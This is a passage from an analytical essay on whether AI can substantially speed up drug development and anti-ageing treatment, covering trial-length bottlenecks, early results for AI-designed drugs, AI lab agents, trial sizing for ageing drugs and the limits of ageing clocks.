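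AI can reduce latency, the time one treatment takes to go from idea to patient, or increase throughput, the number of successful treatments per year. A person who is already old depends mainly on latency.

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, with five for laboratory research and seven for trials and approval. If AI cuts the laboratory stage to one year, the programme still takes eight years, which is 1.5 times as fast. Even an instant laboratory stage would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Saving four years would still matter to some people. On the assumptions behind the earlier table of waiting times, a 75-year-old has a 48% chance of living another 12 years and a 68% chance of living another eight.

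The 12-year total is at the short end of the 12 to 15 years that Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) gives as the usual time from research to approval in the United States. The article also reports one estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports a more modest finding from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development that AI agents can shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about ten weeks.

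Industry-wide figures don't yet show a speed-up. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) reports that drug development took longer from start to finish, matching the slowest point of the past decade. This is weak evidence about the future, since many of the drugs now completing development entered it before today's AI existed. But any gains from AI so far have been too small to outweigh whatever is slowing the industry down.

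Throughput could improve much more. Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that about 10% of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, while *Sources & Evidence* cites a 2019 estimate of 13.8% by Wong, Siah and Lo. If better design raised the rate from 12% to 50%, the same trials would yield about four times as many drugs, though each drug would still take as long as before. Timmerman Report's modelling suggests that improving clinical success would help more than an equal improvement in speed or cost, especially in Phase II, where researchers first test whether a drug helps patients. Much of the industry's AI work still concentrates on earlier steps.

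A higher success rate can also shorten the wait for a cure when researchers have to learn from one failure before trying again. Suppose each attempt to cure a disease takes eight years and begins only after the previous one fails. The first success would come after an average of 67 years at a 12% success rate, and after 16 years at 50%. Real developers test many candidates at once and drop the worst ones early, so actual waits would be shorter at either rate.

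Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take one year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo replies that however confident researchers are in a drug, they must still recruit patients, follow them for long enough and satisfy regulators.

Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, are slow and expensive even though a rat model predicts unusually well which drugs will work in people. Nearly 84% of the large final trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

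The example shows that a high chance of success does not by itself make trials short. It doesn't fully answer Amodei, whose point concerns drugs with very large effects. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer participants than one that prevented a third of them. Researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures in the comparison group. Such waits are short in a pandemic, because many people catch the disease within months, but they are long for diseases of old age and even longer for ageing itself.

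Slow trials also hold back AI drug design. Teslo argues that models trained mainly on data from cells and animals can't reliably predict what a drug will do in people. The missing data have to come from trials, especially small early ones, so better drug design depends on running more of those trials faster. She recommends copying Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that sites there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as in the United States.

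### Slow experiments, missing data and slow feedback

Much of the delay comes before any trial begins. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, his November 2024 reply to Amodei, McCarty looks for bottlenecks in laboratory work and leaves aside trials and animal studies. He shares Amodei's hopes but thinks two physical problems stand in the way: experiments are slow, and cells are too complex for biologists to measure properly.

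Biomedical research is slow partly because living things take time to grow and partly because the work is tedious. Human cells divide about once a day. Nearly all experiments in molecular biology require copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. A made-to-order human gene costs several hundred dollars, so biologists run fewer experiments than they would like.

McCarty thinks researchers can shorten many of these steps. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which laboratories use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes, while a salt-marsh bacterium called *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020. He thinks another hundredfold drop would be one of the best ways to speed up experiments. If he is right, engineering could shrink the part of research that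 AI can't shorten, but someone has to do that engineering.

Automation may be harder than it sounds. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to detect an oily residue that nobody had told it to look for.

The complexity of cells limits what any researcher can work out by thought alone. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe in the world, yet nobody knows what hundreds of its genes do. Biologists often can't tell whether a plant gene will work in it until they try. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal.

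One proposed solution is a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments. McCarty badly wants one but points out that biologists can't build it by computation alone, because it needs much better measurements of real cells. AI could help produce those measurements, which would then improve the AI, but the early rounds of that loop still run at the speed of ordinary laboratory work.

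Sceptics about rapid cures worry about the lack of data on whole bodies as well as on cells. Language and image models became good by learning from billions of real texts and pictures. No similar dataset exists for the human body. It would have to include detailed molecular records of people of different ages, sexes, ancestries and illnesses. Scientific papers about bodies are no substitute for these records, which privacy law makes hard to collect.

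The sceptics add that feedback is slow. A user can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds, so developers can find and fix its mistakes quickly. It may take years or decades to learn whether a drug against ageing works in people and what other effects it has.

Optimists reply that a superintelligence could produce the data itself. It could run trillions of tiny experiments on living tissue and get quick feedback from short-lived animals, such as worms or zebrafish bred to develop cancer within weeks. It might also simulate the body from its atoms upwards, using simpler models for the larger scales, as weather forecasters do. Sceptics answer that bodily processes range from chemical events lasting femtoseconds to decades of ageing, and that biology has no basic laws as simple as those behind weather models. They also expect the early patients of any radically new treatment, such as microscopic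 repair robots, to die in unforeseen ways.

Mass experiments would do a lot to fix the shortage of data but would only partly fix the slow feedback. They could show within a month how a million compounds affect human tissue, but not how someone treated at 60 will be at 80. Studies of short-lived animals such as worms and fish give quick results about ageing, but those results may not hold in people. Simulation would solve both problems if it worked, but its defenders admit that simulating every atom would take far too much computing power today. They are counting on a superintelligence to find a way.

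*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fields. AI has produced new algorithms quickly in theoretical computer science, and the paper predicts that other sciences will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove delays in checking results. It proposes that contract laboratories let AI systems order experiments directly. That would cut the time spent arranging an experiment, but not the time the cells or animals need.

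### Why estimates range from 1.5 times to far more than ten

Some critics think Amodei's tenfold figure is much too low. The AI he describes is somewhat smarter than the best people, and the critics see no reason for it to stay near that level for five to ten years. A superintelligence might build robots that run laboratories day and night, molecular-scale machines, and computers millions of times more efficient than today's. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks extra intelligence will bring smaller and smaller gains as physical limits become the main constraint. He also expects AI to find ways around many of those limits eventually, so much of the dispute is about how quickly that would happen.

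By the bottleneck formula, if AI made 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole would go 9.2 times faster. Making that 90% a million times faster would raise the overall speedup only to about tenfold. But if AI could make 99% of the work 100 times faster, the whole would go about 50 times faster. To go far beyond tenfold, a superintelligence would have to replace waiting with computation. Amodei's best example of something similar is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Nobody has yet used computation to replace decades of observing a human body.

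The next table applies different assumptions to the 12-year drug programme. The figures are illustrative and cover only latency.

| Assumption | Laboratory stage | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1× |
| AI makes laboratory research 5 times faster | 1 year | 7 years | 8 years | 1.5× |
| AI also shortens trials and approval by 20% | 1 year | 5.6 years | 6.6 years | 1.8× |
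| Trials and approval take one year, as Amodei suggests | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 6× |
| Laboratory research is also 25 times faster | 0.2 years | 1 year | 1.2 years | 10× |
| Simulation replaces most testing in people | 0.2 years | 0.25 years | 0.45 years | 27× |

Most of the difference between a 1.5-fold and a tenfold speed-up comes from the length of trials. As long as trials and approval take seven years, no improvement in AI scientists can make the programme twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires one-year trials and a laboratory stage of about ten weeks. The speed-up in the last row is possible only if regulators and patients trust a simulation in place of most human evidence, and no current model of the body would justify that trust.

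Amodei could object that he is forecasting total progress, and that thousands of programmes could run in parallel. That defence is fair if most of the coming century's advances are independent of one another, but weaker where each advance builds on patients' results from the previous one. In ten years, a field with an eight-year latency can complete one round of development, while a field with a two-year latency can complete five. De Grey's route to longevity escape velocity relies on successive generations of therapies, so for ageing the number of rounds may matter more than the number of drugs.

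## What drugs made with AI have shown so far

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But companies have tested enough of these drugs in people to show where AI has saved time and where it hasn't.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

Rentosertib is the clearest example of a drug made with AI, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease in which the lungs gradually scar and stiffen for no known reason. The company used a program called PandaOmics to look for a protein that might drive the scarring, and identified TNIK, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for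 Rentosertib*. The company then used a second program, Chemistry42, to design molecules to block it.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the program used the structure of one region of the target protein, TNIK, to generate molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular spot there. The final molecule also has a water-repelling part that fills a deep pocket in the protein.

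Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the start of the project to a preclinical candidate, the molecule that a company picks to prepare for human trials. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a range of 12 to 18 months for 22 Insilico candidates, compared with a usual 2.5 to four years. Insilico puts its average at 13 months in *AI Meets IPF*. The comparison with the usual time is loose because each company decides for itself when a molecule is ready, and the usual figure comes from other firms working on other diseases.

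*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2025) reported the first test of whether the drug might work. In this phase IIa trial, a small early version of phase II, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Patients kept taking their usual medicines. The main aim was to check safety, and patients tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

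The drug's effect on the lungs drew more attention. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml among patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml among those on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo.

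As a rough illustration, those intervals imply a difference of about 119 ml between the two groups, give or take 130 ml. The true effect could be very large, or there could be none. The trial also tested three dosing schedules, which gave three chances for one of them to look good by luck. The investigators asked for longer trials with more patients from around the world.

In September 2026, Insilico began a phase III trial, the large study needed to confirm a drug's benefit. It should enrol 320 patients, who will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and Insilico expects it to run until the end of 2029. If half the patients get the drug and their results vary as much as in the earlier trial, the margin of error would shrink from 130 ml to about 43 ml, small enough to confirm a benefit of 119 ml or rule it out. All three lead investigators work in China, so the trial may not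 provide the worldwide sample that the earlier team wanted.

Insilico took between one and 2.5 years less than the usual 2.5 to four years to get the drug to the clinic. Phase III started 15 months after the phase IIa results were published, and that trial alone will take more than three years, even though each patient takes the drug for only one year. In a 12-year drug programme, saving one to 2.5 years makes the programme only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, as the bottleneck formula would suggest.

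### Zasocitinib and the dispute over its label

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on some of the signals that cause inflammation. Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion, reports that about 70% of patients on it in two main phase III trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda also tested it directly against Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib got completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

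If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will probably call it the first AI-designed drug on the market. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI let researchers design and screen far more compounds than they otherwise could.

Extrapolations gives a different picture of how Nimbus and its partner, the software company Schrödinger, searched for drugs against TYK2. They relied on physics-based modelling, particularly free energy perturbation, which calculates from physical forces how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Unlike most of what people now call AI, this method doesn't learn from examples. However, Extrapolations describes work on TYK2's active site, and zasocitinib binds to a different part of the protein, so this account doesn't establish how much machine learning went into the final molecule.

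Sotyktu already worked by blocking TYK2, so AI did not find zasocitinib's target. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a protein they already know is worth blocking. We can learn little from it about whether AI can work out what causes a disease, which is the harder problem in ageing.

The label also affects how many failures to count. Schrödinger dropped its own leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, after two patients died in an early trial, and IntuitionLabs lists it as a failed AI drug. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure.

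Other failed drugs have clearer origins. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that the AI company Exscientia helped design, did not get past phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 reached phase IIa, where it proved safe but worked no better than a placebo. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early-stage trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*.

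### Success rates by phase

Individual cases can't show whether drugs made with AI succeed more often than other drugs. In 2024, analysts at Boston Consulting Group made a first count of how these drugs had done in clinical trials. Jayanth introduces the count in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*. It covered about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket. In phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small group of people, 80–90% of them succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In phase II, the rate was about 40%, which ProMarket describes as ordinary for the industry.

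The data company PitchBook also put phase II success at 40%, but compared it with a current industry average of 29%. The same result therefore looks like a substantial improvement in PitchBook's analysis and no improvement in the other. PitchBook added that AI-focused companies had completed just ten clinical trials. If all ten were phase II trials, 40% would mean four successes, and ordinary drugs with a 29% chance each would do at least that well about a third of the time.

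A newer figure has the same weakness. In 2026 PYMNTS reported that 45% of phase II drugs from companies built around AI advance to the next stage, compared with 29% across the industry. It names no original source for the 45% and notes that the clinical data are limited. The 29% matches PitchBook's figure, so the 45% may come from an update of PitchBook's count, but this is a guess. Advancing is also a weaker test than succeeding, because a company with few other products has a strong reason to continue with a drug whose results are only encouraging.

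IQVIA made a fairer comparison between programmes in which it could verify the use of AI, all from small companies, and programmes from similar companies that did not use AI. The AI programmes did much better in phase I and about the same in phase II. Too few had gone through phase III to analyse. The group of AI programmes was still small, and success rates across the whole industry had not changed.

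| Source of the figures | Phase I: AI drugs | Phase I: comparison | Phase II: AI drugs | Phase II: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, from ProMarket | 80–90% | about 50% | about 40% | about 40% |
| PitchBook, from BioSpace | above average | 40–65% | 40% | 29% |
| PYMNTS | no figure | no figure | 45% | 29% |
| IQVIA | 75% | much lower | same as comparison | same as AI drugs |

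The phase I advantage appears in three of these counts and is probably real. The phase II advantage appears only in comparisons with the industry as a whole, and it disappears when IQVIA compares like with like. Xu and colleagues, who have reason to be optimistic about AI, also wrote that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase II about as often as other drugs.

A higher success rate in phase I would still be useful. If AI only helped weak drugs pass safety tests, more of them should fail in phase II, and IQVIA finds no sign of that. As an illustration, suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 50% pass phase I and 40% of those pass phase II, so 20 pass both. Raising phase I success to 75%, with phase II success unchanged, would bring the total to 30.

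Some of that gain may come from easier targets. IQVIA found that the largest share of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. If earlier drugs have hit the same target without harming people, a new one is more likely to pass phase I, whether or not AI designed it. Companies throughout the industry often choose familiar targets, so this doesn't explain the whole advantage. A proper test would compare AI and non-AI drugs aimed at the same targets, but there are too few AI drugs for that so far.

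### Good molecules for the wrong targets

In August 2026, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published a critique of AI in drug research by a group led by Andreas Bender. The group found "disappointingly limited" evidence that AI has made a difference to patients, and argued that researchers have mostly applied AI where data are plentiful instead of where drugs fail. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the critique, explains the argument in *AI in Drug R&D*.

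AI does well when it has many relevant observations, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all these conditions. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures, and proteins fold in such similar ways across species that data from one species help predict structures in another. Finding a molecule that sticks to a given protein also meets the conditions fairly well. But to work as a drug, the molecule must also reach the right tissue at a sufficient dose and improve the patient's health without affecting other proteins. Databases hold more than a million molecules known to bind to some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

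The critics' deeper worry is that researchers may be measuring the wrong things. A compound's effect on one type of cell at one concentration may be a poor guide to its effect in a patient, and a second laboratory sometimes repeats the same experiment and gets a different result. Collecting more data of this kind makes an AI model more precise at predicting the wrong thing. Bender's group also wants companies to judge a model by whether it changes a decision, such as which compound to drop, because two models with the same overall score can be useful for different jobs.

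Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, reaches a similar conclusion. She divides drug discovery into three steps: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI's most visible progress has been in the second step. She argues that the industry is getting good at making drugs, but often for the wrong targets. Just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline, and the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen sharply over the previous decade.

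Shaywitz points out that a drug aimed at the right target can still fail in phase II because too little of it reaches the tissue or the trial is badly designed. So the flat phase II rates don't prove that AI picks bad targets, though they fit the general argument well. Phase I depends heavily on the qualities of the molecule, which AI can improve, while phase II depends much more on whether biologists have understood the disease.

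Neither Koller nor the Bender group thinks this limit is permanent. Koller expects AI to transform human health eventually, and she thinks models of particular diseases would be enough, without a complete model of human biology. Both criticisms apply to software that learns from existing data, but Amodei's "virtual biologist" would run its own experiments. Evidence about whether AI can do that kind of research is therefore more relevant to his forecast.

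### AI agents in the laboratory

Anthropic formed a biology group in spring 2026 to see whether AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision, could speed up the kind of discovery that led to CRISPR. It announced its first result that September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, which Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or even months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein. Anthropic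 calls the system ART.

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. People wrote the initial instructions and carried out all the experiments. Early tests suggest that scientists might be able to program ART as they do CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what ART does. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the work when it was announced.

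Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own, as The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing its findings. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, the team had regularly used Anthropic's models for three years and given them important results about the enzyme. Mestre asked whether Claude had reasoned its way to the answer or had partly drawn on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on what users typed in, and that its biologists could not see those inputs.

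Both accounts could be true, since the agents and the Copenhagen team may have spotted the same pattern separately. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Mestre is right about the four years, people found ART well before Claude did, so the result is better evidence that Claude searched quickly than that it had an idea human biologists could not have reached. Finding out what the system does and whether it is useful will probably take longer than the search, as it did with CRISPR.

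*Claude accelerates protein design* describes another of Anthropic's results that outside laboratories checked. Two of Anthropic's models designed binders, which are proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, for 15 targets. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested the proteins and found working binders for 14 of the targets. For at least four targets, the best designs bound at least as tightly as any previously reported. This is strong evidence that a general AI model can do the design work, but the critics agree that AI is already good at this step. Anthropic also acknowledges that laboratory testing of the designs still takes weeks.

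The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* covers a smaller test, in which Claude analysed measurements of a chemical sample. Claude estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%, and suggested the same follow-up test the laboratory had already run. It finished its report within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's report came four days after the first measurement. But a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to analyse a sample by hand, so Claude made the analysis perhaps twice as fast, and most of the four days must have been spent on other things. The Next Web notes that Anthropic reported these results itself.

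### Which stages have become shorter

The best evidence that AI shortens a stage of drug development is for choosing a preclinical candidate. Insilico has taken 12 to 18 months across 22 candidates, which is 40–75% less than the usual time. Searching through biological data and designing proteins have also become much faster, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Nobody has shown that AI similarly shortens the time it takes to discover what causes a disease.

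Clinical development has not become shorter. IQVIA blames the slowdown in 2025 on longer trials, with slow enrolment as an important cause, and on longer gaps between trials. The chemist Peter Coveney also argues in Scientific Computing World that choosing drug candidates was never the main obstacle to getting new drugs to patients, though he accepts that AI may have sped up that step.

AI could still shorten some of the time drugs spend in clinical testing without any new biology. Shaywitz expects it to help companies find suitable patients, choose trial sites, manage data and draft documents for regulators. Those jobs take up part of the enrolment period and of the gaps between trials, such as the 15 months before rentosertib's phase III trial began. Doing them faster would not shorten the 52 weeks that each patient in that trial must spend on the drug or placebo.

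## How long it takes to show that a treatment slows ageing

Rentosertib's final trial can be that short because pulmonary fibrosis makes the lungs measurably worse within a year. Ageing does its damage over decades, so researchers who gave a drug to healthy 50-year-olds might wait 20 years or more to learn whether it delayed heart disease, cancer and dementia. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case of a problem that affects all chronic diseases, and says the size and length of the trials have deterred investors.

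Healthy people also have less reason than the sick to accept risk. Someone with advanced cancer may put up with severe side effects for a few more months of life, but someone who feels well and would take a drug for decades probably won't tolerate such effects. An ageing drug therefore has to be safer than most, and proving this takes more people and more time.

Another difficulty is that regulators have no agreed endpoint (a result that would count as success in a trial) for ageing. They approve drugs for particular conditions, called indications, and ageing isn't one of them. A company with a drug that slowed ageing would have to seek approval to treat a single illness, such as heart disease.

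### The TAME trial

Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) is a planned trial that would give regulators such an endpoint. The American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial* describes a six-year study of more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 American research institutions. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for over 60 years. The planners chose it largely for its safety, and a new molecule designed by AI would have no comparable safety record.

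The trial would count several outcomes together, which *Metformin directly targets the H3K27me3 demethylase KDM6A/UTX* lists as cardiovascular events, cancer, dementia, death and some measures of how well people function. Nir Barzilai, the ageing researcher who leads the effort, told the physician and podcast host Peter Attia that heart disease, cancer, cognitive disease and death would each count as one point. When Attia asked why a death shouldn't count as three, Barzilai replied that each is an outcome and leads to health spending.

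A combined endpoint produces results sooner, because more people fall ill in a given year than die. But a drug that only prevented heart attacks could meet this endpoint without slowing ageing, so the researchers would have to check that it delayed several diseases.

Barzilai had persuaded the FDA to accept the design by 2019 and had found much of the money, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. In August 2026 the American Federation for Aging Research was still looking for donors to launch the trial, and the wait for money had lasted longer than the trial itself would. MedPath reports an estimated cost of $45–70 million and says fundraising is hard because metformin is a generic drug, so no company has much to gain from a good result.

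If TAME succeeds, its backers hope the FDA will make ageing an indication, which would give companies a reason to develop other drugs for it. *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials* is a little more cautious. It suggests the result could lead regulators to accept ageing "or at least multimorbidity" (having several diseases at once).

### How many people a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of deaths that a trial must record before it can show that a treatment lowers the death rate:

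deaths needed = 4 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 4 applies when half the participants get the treatment.

The table converts numbers of deaths into numbers of participants, assuming that 2% of untreated participants die each year. That is roughly the death rate at age 71 under the assumptions used for the earlier tables. The figures are illustrative and ignore the rise in the death rate during the trial.

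| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | People needed for 1 year | People needed for 5 years | People needed for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820 | 150,000 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 35,000 | 7,300 | 3,800 |
| 50% | 65 | 4,400 | 910 | 470 |

A 20% cut in the risk of death would give people the risk of someone about two years younger. A six-year trial that counted only deaths would need about 6,200 people to detect this, twice as many as TAME plans to enrol. If 4% of untreated participants had a first event from the combined endpoint each year, instead of the 2% who die, about 3,200 people would be enough. The 4% is an assumption, but the comparison shows why TAME's designers count diseases as well as deaths.

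Trials in younger people would need to be far larger. At age 45 the death rate is only about 0.2% a year, so detecting the same 20% cut within five years would take about 70,000 people. Researchers will therefore probably test ageing drugs on people in their late sixties and seventies, even if the drugs would do more good when started earlier.

### Whether strong treatments are quick to test

The table partly supports Amodei's claim that very effective drugs are quick to test. Testing a treatment that halved the death rate would take about an eighth as many people as testing one that cut it by a fifth. Complete rejuvenation would be even easier to detect. In a one-year trial of 1,000 people aged about 71, researchers would expect ten deaths in the untreated half and probably none in the treated half.

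But a drug that slows ageing without reversing it has almost no effect at first, because the treated and untreated groups start the trial at the same biological age and diverge only gradually. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, which would add decades to a young adult's life. After one year, the treated group would be biologically half a year younger than the untreated group, and its death rate would be about 5% lower. The death rate would be 23% lower after five years and 41% lower after ten.

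| Length of the trial | People needed to detect a halving of the speed of ageing |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 2 million |
| 5 years | about 14,000 |
| 10 years | about 1,400 |

These figures are also illustrative. They come from applying the same formula to the average difference over the trial, assuming death rates start at 2% and rise by 11% a year. Counting diseases as well as deaths would reduce the figures, but the pattern would stay the same. So Amodei's claim holds for treatments that reverse ageing, but not for treatments that slow it, however powerful they are.

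His claim also leaves out rare harms. In a five-year trial with 910 people, about 455 would take the drug. If none of them suffered a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 150. At that rate, more than 600,000 of 100 million users would suffer it. A more effective drug can be proven in a smaller trial, but a smaller trial reveals less about safety. Teslo notes that researchers can also stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, which would leave less time for harms to appear.

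Other harms might appear only after decades. Someone who starts a drug at 40 could take it for 60 years, and no five-year trial, however large, can detect a cancer that takes 20 years to develop. The drug's benefit might also fade. These worries matter less to a 75-year-old, who would probably not live long enough without the drug to suffer such a harm. Older people could reasonably take an ageing drug first, and their experience would help younger people decide.

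### Ageing clocks

Researchers could avoid much of the wait if they had a good surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement to use in place of the slow outcome. The main candidates are ageing clocks. Most rely on DNA methylation, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. A laboratory measures the tags in a blood sample, and a statistical model converts them into a biological age or a pace of ageing.

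What a clock measures depends on what its developers trained it to predict. The earliest clocks predicted a person's age in years. A perfect clock of that kind would be useless in a trial, because it would give the same reading whether or not a treatment worked. Later clocks such as PhenoAge and GrimAge predict the risk of death. GrimAge's developers built it from data on blood proteins, smoking and deaths among about 2,400 people in a long-running American heart study.

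DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is ageing instead of how old their body is. Its developers tracked 19 measures of blood chemistry and organ function in 817 New Zealanders from age 26 to 45, then trained a model to estimate each person's rate of decline from a blood sample taken at 45. A reading of 1 means one year of biological ageing per calendar year.

A measurement can predict death without being a valid surrogate for it. Grey hair predicts death because older people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't delay death. For an ageing clock to stand in for the real outcome, a treatment that improves the reading must also delay disease and death by a predictable amount. In *Biomarker Strategies for Geroscience-Guided Clinical Trials*, Justice, Kuchel and colleagues (2019) write that laboratories must be able to measure a blood marker of ageing reliably, and that the marker must be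 relevant to ageing, predict the outcomes of trials and respond to treatment. They drew up a shortlist of candidates but found no consensus on any marker.

Surrogates can fail even for diseases that researchers understand much better than ageing. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. In September 2026 the company said the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a large trial.

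Amodei guesses that the most important requirement for doubling the human lifespan may be reliable, "non-Goodhart-able" markers of ageing. The term refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. AI could make this problem worse. If a system searched millions of compounds for the one that most improved a clock's reading, it might well find one that altered the chemical tags without affecting ageing.

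### The calorie-restriction trial

The CALERIE trial shows how far today's clocks are from meeting these conditions. Eating less lengthens the lives of several animal species, and CALERIE tested its effects on 220 healthy adults with an average age of 38. Researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of them to eat 25% fewer calories for two years, while the rest ate as they liked. The dieters cut their intake by about 12% on average.

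*Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) later ran clocks on stored blood from 197 of the participants. Other teams applied different measures to the same trial. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* calculated a biological age from ordinary clinical tests, and *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* examined groups of individual methylation sites.

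| Measure | Result of eating less |
|---|---|
| Biological age from clinical tests | rose by 0.11 years per year, compared with 0.71 in the control group |
| DunedinPACE | pace of ageing slowed by 2–3% |
| PhenoAge and GrimAge | no difference from the control group |
| Methylation sites linked to a person's age | shifted slightly towards older age |

Depending on the measure, the diet nearly stopped ageing, slowed it a little, had no effect or made people older. Waziry and colleagues think DunedinPACE may be more sensitive to a two-year change because it tracks the rate of decline, while the other two clocks estimate risk built up over a lifetime. That is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because follow-up ended with the diet, and researchers would have expected fewer than one death in two years in a group this young and small.

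The team also estimates, from studies that followed people for longer, that a 2–3% slower pace of ageing corresponds to a 10–15% lower risk of death. A rough calculation suggests that a reduction that large would take decades. After two years of ageing 2.5% more slowly, a person would be about 18 days biologically younger than they would otherwise have been, and their risk of death about 0.5% lower. After 40 years, they would be a year younger and their risk about 10% lower. The estimate therefore depends on people keeping up the diet and continuing to age more slowly for most of adult life.

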